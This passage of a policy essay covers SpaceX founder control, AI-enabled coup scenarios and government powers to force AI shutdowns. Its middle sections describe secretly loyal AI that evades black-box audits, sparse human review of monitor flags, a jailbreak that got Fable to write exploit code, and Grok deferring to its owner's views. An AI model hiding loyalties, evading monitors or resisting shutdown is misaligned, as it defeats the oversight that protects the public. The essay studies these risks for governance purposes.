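In 2022, Musk already controlled SpaceX, which was still a private company, and his decisions about its Starlink satellite internet service affected a war. Ukraine's army had depended on Starlink since soon after Russia invaded that February. In September, Ukrainian forces sent sea drones carrying explosives toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection before they arrived.

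Musk's actions are partly disputed. In the biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there, and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, accepting that Starlink had not been working there before the attack.

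In July 2025, Reuters reported a different incident. People familiar with the order said Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate. If Reuters was right, Musk took away a service that soldiers were using, which is more serious than declining to extend it.

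The refusal over Crimea is the better-established event, since Musk confirmed it. Many people would accept his reasons. The United States had sanctions on Crimea, and a company might well not want to help attack another country's navy. But the decision affected the course of a war, and by his own account he made it himself. Under a charter like SpaceX's present one, a board could not overrule such a decision for long. The US government had more influence because it could pay for the service and negotiate terms. In 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had bought Starlink service for Ukraine.

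### The case for and against founder control

Before SpaceX's shares went on sale, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include many public pension funds, objected to the terms. In a June 9 letter to the company, it argued that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in governance, even as their economic stake grew (CII, 2026). A pension fund could lose money through a bad acquisition or a deal that favored Musk's other companies and have no practical way to change the management.

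Musk defends his control by saying he needs it to plan ahead. In a July interview with The Economist, quoted by Webull, he said he wanted to focus on the next five to ten years and that public companies are under constant pressure to deliver good quarterly results. Technology companies have long defended dual-class shares this way (Fortune, 2026). The argument has some merit for SpaceX, which spent years and a great deal of money on reusable rockets before they paid off.

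Investors also knew the terms when they bought. Mark Uyeda, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has argued that people who dislike SpaceX's governance need not buy its shares. Avoiding them is harder for a pension fund that invests through an index fund, which buys shares in every company in a stock index whether or not its customers like the governance.

The argument about long-term planning justifies protecting a founder from impatient shareholders for some years. It doesn't obviously justify making him impossible to dismiss even for a crime, or letting his family inherit the protection. A company could limit the founder's extra votes to a fixed period, or let independent directors remove him for serious misconduct. Investors can also consent only for themselves. The Ukrainian soldiers who relied on Starlink had not agreed to SpaceX's charter, and people affected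 by a powerful AI system would not have agreed to the charter of the company that controls it.

### People the charter does not bind

A company's charter and bylaws govern its shareholders, directors and officers, but they don't stop a prosecutor from charging the company or its founder, or a regulator from refusing a license. For example, SpaceX's rules about the Texas Business Court cover disputes with shareholders, so they don't apply to the NAACP's lawsuit over the gas turbines in Memphis. A judge in a case like that can order the company to stop an activity even if the founder has 86% of the votes.

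Pressure from a regulator has already led Musk to give up a position that shareholders had let him keep. In 2018 the SEC accused him of misleading investors with a tweet about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting wrongdoing, paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for at least three years, though he stayed chief executive. In a serious enough case, the SEC can ask a federal court to bar someone from serving as an officer or director of any listed company. If a court did that to Musk, the removal clause in SpaceX's charter would not protect his job. But he would still own his shares, and could use them to elect the directors who chose his successor.

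## How AI workers could free a leader from needing people's consent

Even a founder nobody can fire needs people to write software, guard data centers and keep the machines working. Those people can refuse, talk to a journalist or resign. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to resign to get Sam Altman reinstated, and another company's staff could use the same threat to stop a chief executive.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups. In episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where military rulers had to hand power back to a more democratic government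 because so many people were unhappy with them and the country couldn't function without those people's cooperation.

If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader might not need their cooperation. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes illegitimate power, relying on AI in place of human supporters. Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and robots that can replace soldiers. No such AI existed when they wrote in April 2025. They make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup, and think the most likely plotter would start out wanting much less power.

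They also estimate how large an AI workforce could be. By 2030 the largest AI company's chips might perform about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between a million (10^23 / 10^17) and ten billion (10^23 / 10^13) human-equivalent workers. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. AI may also turn out to be less efficient than a brain, which would lower these numbers. But even a million workers would be many times the staff of any AI company.

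### A lab leader who stops needing a staff

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the danger with a fictional lab leader. In 2030 the US government merges all frontier AI development into one project and puts Dr. Nathan Reeves in charge. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will misuse the technology, so he consults an AI adviser that only he can use, and it suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing wrong, and the military deploys drones and communication networks built on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

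In this story, the government gives Reeves a military customer and a monopoly on frontier AI. A private founder would have to win both. Reeves also relies on three other advantages: AI workers loyal to him, secret loyalties in the AI he supplies to others, and exclusive access to the most capable models.

To replace his staff, Reeves needs loyal AI workers, meaning that they carry out orders human engineers would refuse, not that they feel any loyalty. He could get them without revealing any plan. In another scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers argue successfully that these would hurt productivity. The system will therefore obey unethical but legal instructions, which could include an order to build a hidden loyalty into the next model.

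Managers have ordinary commercial reasons to want obedient AI, and it is hard to specify when an AI system should disobey. The system may know too little about events outside the company to judge whether an order is lawful, and a dishonest manager could give it false information.

A loyal AI workforce won't free a leader who still needs people for something essential. AI companies still need people, though for less than before. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still decide whether to begin an expensive training run or release a model.

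But people check very little of what the AI workers do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of these. Staff therefore read at most one transcript in a million, although engineers also see what the AI produces for their own projects. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could exploit this lack of review. An executive who wanted to alter a model quietly could also exploit it.

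For a while, automation might make the remaining employees more powerful. If 20 people did the work that once took 2,000, a few resignations could halt it. But a leader could find 20 loyal people much more easily than 2,000.

### Keeping a loyalty secret

Besides an openly loyal workforce, Reeves needs to build a secret loyalty into the systems he supplies, because no army would knowingly buy robots that answer to their supplier. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists AI company executives among those who might benefit from a secret loyalty. It argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with a loyalty that a company admits to, but that a hidden one needs technical defenses.

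In 2025 a company would have needed skilled people to do much of the work this requires, and any of them could have reported it. If AI systems could do the work alone, no person would be involved who could report it. Reeves would be most likely to get caught the first time, because existing models or the remaining engineers might notice and object. After that, each generation of loyal models could help build the next.

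Reeves would also have to avoid discovery for years. On AXRP, Davidson imagined a company training a secretly loyal model. Five years later, someone invents a better test and runs it on a stored copy. To prevent this, the company would have to control every copy of the model and the records of its training data. Davidson thought a company considering such a plan might not know until quite late whether it could avoid discovery.

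### Having the best AI to oneself

Reeves's adviser is useful to him partly because nobody else has one like it. Davidson and colleagues think a lab leader could gain this kind of exclusive access without a dramatic takeover. Companies will probably keep the most dangerous abilities from the public and even from many employees. The chief executive could still demand unrestricted access, perhaps by arguing that it would save time. Once AI did the research, fewer employees would need to use the best models.

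With this access, the leader could plan better than any opponent, break into opponents' computer systems, or design new weapons. The AI could also work out how to hide a loyalty from auditors with only weaker tools.

The advantage would disappear if other people had AI nearly as good. Open models were only four months behind closed ones when Epoch AI measured the gap, but that gap would matter more if AI took over AI research. Davidson has estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months after full automation as three years brought before it. A company four months ahead could then have a lead like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, a 2019 model whose writing often became incoherent within a few paragraphs.

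The AI would also have to be good at politics. In his interview, Davidson cited studies in which AI came close to matching the most persuasive people, but he expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics. A computer can check a program at once, while a political plan may take years to succeed or fail.

### Why a president wouldn't need secrecy

A head of state already lawfully commands an army. A president who wanted military robots to obey presidential orders could say so publicly and argue that this is what "commander in chief" means. Davidson thinks that would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. Opponents would know what the president was doing and would have to stop it in court, in Congress or inside the military.

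A lab leader has the best models by default but no soldiers, and so would have to get AI systems loyal to the leader into an army without anyone noticing. Davidson couldn't think of an arms manufacturer that had ever staged a coup with its own weapons. A manufacturer would need soldiers, whom the military trains to respect the law, and would have to conspire with other suppliers. If weapons became fully autonomous and one company dominated the supply of AI, that company would need neither soldiers nor other suppliers. Even so, Davidson considered the risk of a company coup more speculative and thought the technical hurdle was much higher.

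Musk is in the lab leader's position. SpaceX sells services to the Pentagon, but he has no legal authority over troops, so he would need the government to buy his AI and trust it with weapons. A president who wanted to use SpaceX's AI would need the company's cooperation or a legal way to compel it.

### Grok and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Users soon found that it sometimes searched for Musk's position on a controversial subject before giving its own, which surprised some experts, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering* (2025).

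Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user reported that Grok had looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, Grok gave a long answer with a table of arguments.

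Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company attaches to every conversation, didn't mention Musk's views. Willison's best guess was that the model had information about who owned xAI and, when asked for its opinion, looked up Musk's. He thought there was a good chance nobody had intended this. xAI gave a similar explanation on July 15 and added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

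*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model, apparently Grok, that "systematically" consulted one person's views on some political questions. "Systematically" is a strong word for behavior that changed with the wording of the question and sometimes between users. The behavior also wasn't a secret loyalty, which someone has to build in on purpose and hide. There is no evidence that anyone did so here, and Grok showed its searches to users. But the incident shows that a model can favor its owner's opinions without being instructed to. A company could also falsely claim that a loyalty it built in was unintended, so investigators would need its training records to tell an accident from a plan.

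People did change Grok's instructions on purpose in two other incidents in 2025. In February, users found a line in the system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that Musk wasn't involved. xAI removed the line.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone, whom it didn't name, had bypassed its review process on May 14 and made an unauthorized change to make Grok give a specific answer on a political topic. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has made similar claims, but that isn't evidence that he ordered the change.

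If xAI's explanations are true, these incidents show that an employee could alter a widely used AI system without approval, not that the founder was secretly directing it. The public noticed both changes quickly because they were crude and many people could see the results. Users had less evidence about Grok 4 Heavy, another version of the model. Willison wrote in July 2025 that it was impossible to tell for sure whether the instructions it displayed were its own.

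### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small open models of three sizes hidden loyalties, each to one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that could help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. In new conversations that met this condition, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every size. With a different politician, it appeared in at most one conversation in 100.

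The researchers then audited the models using only their responses, not their inner workings. They tried five fixed techniques, including direct questions, and collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and amount of advance knowledge.

| What the auditor knew in advance | Detection rate per technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
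| The kind of situation that sets off this loyalty | 0% |
| Which politician benefits | 0% to 17% |

The best result, 17%, was five responses out of 30. With samples this small, the true detection rate could be as high as about 10% even where the observed rate was 0%. An automated auditing program also couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones until the researchers gave it both the politician and the situation. People who read its transcripts then found loyal behavior in 40% to 50% of conversations with the loyal models. But the smallest ordinary model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, so even this result doesn't clearly separate loyal models from ordinary ones.

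Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate random samples for signs of trouble. Between a third and 71% of the few top-rated samples were ones the researchers had planted, depending on how much ordinary data they had mixed in. One such sample could be enough to start an investigation, but only if the company let an auditor see the data.

The experiment shows that someone can hide a narrow loyalty from auditors who only question the model. It isn't evidence that any company has done so. Reeves would also need a more sophisticated model, one that could judge for itself when and how to help him in almost any situation. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, it is an open question whether anyone can build one with current methods.

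Other tests have given mixed results. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams uncovered a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The objective was to please an automated grader, not to serve a person. The fourth team, the only one that could see neither the model's inner workings nor its training data, failed. In a later test, an auditor for Anthropic distinguished three models that committed sabotage from two harmless ones, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests have recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

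### What could stop such a leader

Rivals with similar AI might stop a founder. One company's models could inspect another's, and an army could buy from several suppliers. Davidson and colleagues think the danger is much greater with a single leading developer, but still serious with several. The number of leading developers could fall, and those that remain will probably keep their strongest models to themselves. Davidson also points out that equally good AI doesn't help people who have no authority over the machines. If a president has chosen the software for the army's robots, the opposition can't install its own.

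That reply is more convincing about a president than about a founder, who would first have to persuade the army to use the company's AI. As long as several companies compete for military contracts, their rivalry seems to protect fairly well against a founder, though perhaps not against a president who chooses among them.

The AI might also refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse, but they warn that leaders may have access to versions without those restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it used research models that did not refuse unsafe requests. Further training can also make a model stop refusing.

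AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a leader might be afraid to use such a system, because an AI that can hide its loyalty to a founder from everyone else might also be hiding other goals from the founder. Someone who was 95% sure of the AI would still be taking a one-in-20 chance of losing everything. Davidson replied that the company could have better tests than outsiders, and that a model trained to pass the outsiders' tests might still fail the company's. But he accepted that fear could slow a plotter down, because a coup would require putting the AI into military use faster than a cautious company would want.

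Fear of someone else's AI could become an excuse to seize power. Reeves acts because he distrusts the Pentagon, and OpenAI's founders had a similar fear of Demis Hassabis in 2017. A government could likewise respond to a founder who has too much power by taking over every frontier lab, which would create the kind of project Reeves ran.

Davidson and colleagues write that a single AI project might be more secure and end the race between companies, but that outsiders would struggle to audit it and the military would depend on one supplier. They would avoid centralization unless other risks made it necessary, and would then want courts, legislators and several agencies to oversee the project. They are even wary of giving a committee the final say on what AI systems may do, because if the systems always deferred to it, the committee could stage a coup.

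Software alone can't occupy a capital, but Davidson and colleagues say that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. Plotters seize a radio station and some important buildings, announce that the army supports them, and hope that everyone who disagrees is afraid to be the first to resist. Davidson thinks 10% of military AI systems could be enough if they were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A leader could also try to hack an army's robots or build new ones in automated factories.

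Each of these would be difficult. Factories would need land, power and materials, and someone might ask what they were making. Davidson himself doubts that one model could easily control a modern military, which would use hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment. Contractors would review the designs, and security staff would already be looking for foreign sabotage.

A founder who only wanted to ignore a shutdown order would need much less than Reeves, because the founder would not have to occupy a capital or deceive an army. The founder would need enough loyal workers, human or artificial, to keep the system running, and machines that officials could not switch off or seize.

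## How governments and courts can force a shutdown today

In June 2026, the US government made a leading AI company switch off its best models by sending it a letter, and the company complied the same evening. A founder who wanted to keep a system running against orders would face that power and several others. Most of them work by threatening people and property, so the company itself still has to turn off the machines.

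### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

The company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a customer's lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

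Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could only be sure of keeping foreigners out by switching off both models for everyone worldwide. It did so within hours, while its other models stayed available.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to the law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a last resort. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It reported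 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its older and much weaker Haiku 4.5, though it ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a first group of users, which 9to5Mac put at more than 100 US institutions. He lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30, and Fable came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised officials earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for the government's own tests.

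The case shows that a government can take a frontier model away from the public in an evening if the company cooperates. Anthropic had good reasons to cooperate, since it had staff, customers and machines in the United States and had publicly supported giving the government power to block unsafe models. The case is therefore poor evidence about whether a government could stop a founder who would rather pay fines or go to prison than switch a system off.

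The order was also narrower than a full shutdown. As Anthropic described it, the government didn't tell the company to delete the weights or to stop its American employees from using the models. With the public service closed, a founder could still use AI to do research, write software or plan a political campaign. To prevent that, officials would have to ban internal use as well and check that it had stopped. In June they could check compliance by asking Fable a question, but they would need inspectors or informants to check on a model running only inside a company.

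### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Commerce used export controls, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled designs to a colleague who is a French citizen without permanent residence in the United States, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a license for certain exports, without having to consult the public first.

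BIS had often sent such letters to companies that sold chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere. No other country or department had to agree. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the rules didn't require them to.

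Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible, but its strength depends on what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. He discusses three possibilities:

- **The weights.** They fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the safeguards.
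- **Dangerous answers.** The rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This would justify blocking some answers. To justify blocking all foreigners from the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.
- **Any use of the model.** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if they already applied.

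Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. It was written with access to the letter, which Bloomberg had published on June 16. The letter placed the license requirement on the models, not on particular answers. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to people from all countries. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

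The essay's main objection is that a deemed export requires someone to "release" technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release. A Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained about Chinese companies doing this. But an engineer can also reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, and the deemed export rules still exclude finished programs. This comparison seems to favor the essay's reading for ordinary customers, though probably not for employees who handle the weights.

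Whether the order was lawful made little difference during those 19 days, because deliberately violating export controls can mean up to 20 years in prison. A company that thinks an order is unlawful will usually obey it and argue afterward. Anthropic didn't ask a court to block the order, but Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its legal software on Fable, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel it, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the judge little to cancel, and the central legal question is apparently still open.

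BIS has since extended its rules on remote access, though not to the use of models. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule avoids part of the June problem because chips are physical goods, which export law plainly covers.

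### Other powers, and whom they bind

An export-control letter is only one of the legal powers officials could use. In the United States, the others include these:

| Power | Who uses it | Whom or what it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A judge, after someone sues | The company, its officers and staff, and outsiders who knowingly help them | Someone must have grounds to sue |
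| Contempt of court | A judge | Anyone who disobeys an order that binds them | The court must be able to reach the person or their money |
| Regulatory fines | An agency, often with court review | The company, and sometimes its executives | A rich owner may simply pay |
| Seizure of assets | Marshals or police, usually with a court's permission | Bank accounts, buildings and computers in the country | Officials may miss a copy of the weights |
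| Criminal charges | Prosecutors | The company and individual executives | Trials are slow, and prosecutors must prove guilt |
| Emergency statutes | The president | Property and communications that the particular statute covers | Few of these laws fit a domestic AI company |
| Procurement ban | A government department | That department and its contractors | Everyone else can keep using the model |

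A court could issue an injunction quickly. In an emergency, a federal judge can order a company to stop before hearing its side, although such an order normally expires after 14 days. Prosecutors need much longer to convict an executive, but an arrest can disrupt a company long before trial.

The emergency statutes are of limited use for a shutdown. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the act probably would not have supported the Fable order, partly because it exempts "informational materials". The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close radio stations in a national emergency, and wire facilities in a war or when war threatens. That might justify cutting a data center's network links, but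 no president has tried it. Courts have also rejected claims of emergency power. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

### When the owner resists

Cases involving two of Musk's companies show how judges increase the pressure on an owner who resists a court, though neither case was about shutting down an AI system.

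A judge can evidently make delay expensive even for the richest owner. In early 2023 a federal court ordered Twitter, which Musk had bought a few months earlier, to hand over records from Donald Trump's account. Twitter objected to having to keep the request secret, and it missed the deadline. The judge had set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling every day after that. Twitter complied about two days late and owed $350,000, because the judge counted part of a third day. The total would have reached about $51 million after 10 days and $52 billion after 20, although a higher court might have reduced fines that large.

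The second dispute was in Brazil, where in 2024 the network, by then called X, refused to block accounts that Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes had ordered it to block. Musk called the orders censorship. X closed its Brazilian office, which left the judge with fewer people to pressure. Moraes told internet providers to block X and froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to cover X's fines. Starlink at first said it would not block X until Moraes unfroze its accounts, but it gave in within days. X eventually obeyed the orders and paid the fines, and the block ended in October after more than five weeks.

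X's servers outside Brazil kept running throughout. The judge succeeded because X wanted its Brazilian users back and Musk had other property in the country. The judge would have had less influence over an owner who needed neither customers nor money from Brazil.

No AI developer has openly refused a shutdown order in its home country. If one did, officials would probably begin with the company's lawyers and executives and then turn to its suppliers. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and a judge could order them to cut off its access. A founder who owned the data center could not be cut off this way, but officials could still enter the building or have the power cut. The government also has leverage over SpaceX because the company needs licenses to launch rockets and operate satellites.

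A judge could jail the founder for contempt until the company obeyed. The founder would keep the shares and the votes, but any engineer who knowingly kept the system running could also go to jail. Courts can't jail software, so this threat would be much weaker if AI did the engineers' jobs.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had also used the law against Anthropic, but it objected that the company restricted Claude too much. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the military in July 2025, and its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, reports that on February 24 he gave Anthropic three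 days to accept such a term, and that it refused on February 26.

On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered it removed from the department's systems within 180 days. According to Gulf Times, the military had used Claude during strikes on Iran shortly before, so removing it at once might have been difficult. Depending on a model makes it harder for a government to stop using it.

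The ban applies to the military's use of Claude and to contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Other customers can keep using it, so the ban works more as a punishment than as a shutdown. Losing Pentagon business could still persuade a company to change its terms, and SpaceX, which also sells services to the military, would have to take such a threat seriously.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. Swift reports in *Anthropic battle against Defense Department designation moves to DC Circuit* (2026) that a federal judge in San Francisco blocked one of them in March, calling the government's approach "Orwellian" in the ruling. A judge there found the same designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

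On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a national-security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would agree, because it had reversed three major rulings favoring the executive branch since 2018.

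The San Francisco judge in the litigation, Rita Lin, also found that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it was running inside the government's secure systems, according to the law firm Jones Walker. A developer can therefore lose the ability to stop its own model by putting a copy on someone else's machines. A court that ordered Anthropic to shut down every copy would need the Pentagon to cooperate too.

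### Approval without a licensing law

An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up what it called a voluntary framework, under which AI developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the president could not have created a licensing system without support from an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt.

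Ten days later Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which Sam Altman said was at the government's request. The government didn't need to order OpenAI to do this, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. The administration approved a general release in July. That month Kessler told Congress that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the president's framework.

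Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that these steps amount to licensing in practice. In October, his *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the government still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. That month the White House and several AI companies also announced a joint commitment on frontier AI. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a step toward self-regulation.

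Informal approval works on companies that want to sell their models and fear losing the government's goodwill, but it does little about a model that is never released. If a founder kept the best system for internal work, the government would have no release to delay, and if the framework is really voluntary, the founder would have no duty to tell the government that the system exists.

### When the government is the danger

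Officials could use the same powers to punish a company or take control of its AI. Conner imagines an administration that gives only one political party early access to a new model before an election, or that approves a model from a company the president's family has invested in while holding back a competitor's. Under an unpublished framework, the public might never find out about either.

Some critics think the Fable order was retaliation for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth welcomed it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But officials also delayed OpenAI's model two weeks later, and they lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved its filter. Conner, who distrusts the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. The evidence doesn't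 settle whether officials were mainly worried about hacking or angry with Anthropic, partly because the law lets them act without publishing their reasons.

Conner and Rozenshtein both want Congress to set standards for restricting a model, and Conner wants companies to be able to challenge a restriction in court. Lawmakers have proposed several bills, including an AI Kill Switch Act. Kessler, however, told Congress he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

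Officials with this much discretion can also choose to do nothing. A president who relied on a founder's AI for the army or for an election campaign might leave it running however dangerous it became. A court could step in only if somebody sued, and the plaintiff would usually have to show a concrete injury. Legion could show one because it had lost a product it was paying for. People whom a founder had harmed with a secret system might not know they had grounds to sue.

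## Whose law applies to a data center in orbit

If SpaceX ignored an order to switch off its data center in Memphis, a judge could send marshals to the building, but not to a satellite. National law would still apply to computers in orbit, although some people conclude that they would be "legal ghost ships" with no state's law on board. The country that registers a satellite has jurisdiction over it wherever it flies, and the company that operates it is still on the ground. The United States registers SpaceX's satellites and is also where the company is based. Other countries would have far less authority over the satellites, even if the AI on board did them serious harm.

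### The treaty rules

More than 100 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Article II bars states from claiming any part of outer space as territory. German law applies to an airliner over Munich but not to a satellite passing 500 km above the city. If law depended only on territory, no law would apply in orbit, and to that extent the ghost-ship claim is right.

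But jurisdiction can also follow an object. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state that registers a space object "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it in space. The United States therefore has authority over a satellite it has registered, much as it does over an American ship in the middle of the Atlantic.

Governments aren't normally responsible under international law for what private companies do, but Article VI makes them responsible for what their companies do in space. It also requires them to authorize those activities and supervise them continuously. The US government would have to answer to other countries for a SpaceX satellite in a way that it doesn't for a SpaceX building in Tennessee.

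Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a "launching state" can register a space object, meaning a state that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, they agree on which one will register the object. That state tells the United Nations when and where the launch took place, the object's basic orbit and its general function. The state can describe the function in a few words, so the register wouldn't show which AI model a satellite was running or who gave it instructions.

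A ship without a flag has less protection than other ships, because any country's warship may board it on the high seas to check its status. By contrast, one state has jurisdiction over a registered satellite, and no other state has the right to take control of it.

The treaties don't deal with software or define how closely a state must supervise its companies, and no international inspector checks whether it does. A government could supervise very lightly, and other countries could do little except complain.

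Under SpaceX's 2020 terms of service for Starlink, customers recognized Mars as a "free planet" where no government on Earth had authority. But a company and its customers can't cancel a treaty between states. The same terms placed services in orbit around Earth under California law.

### What SpaceX has permission to do

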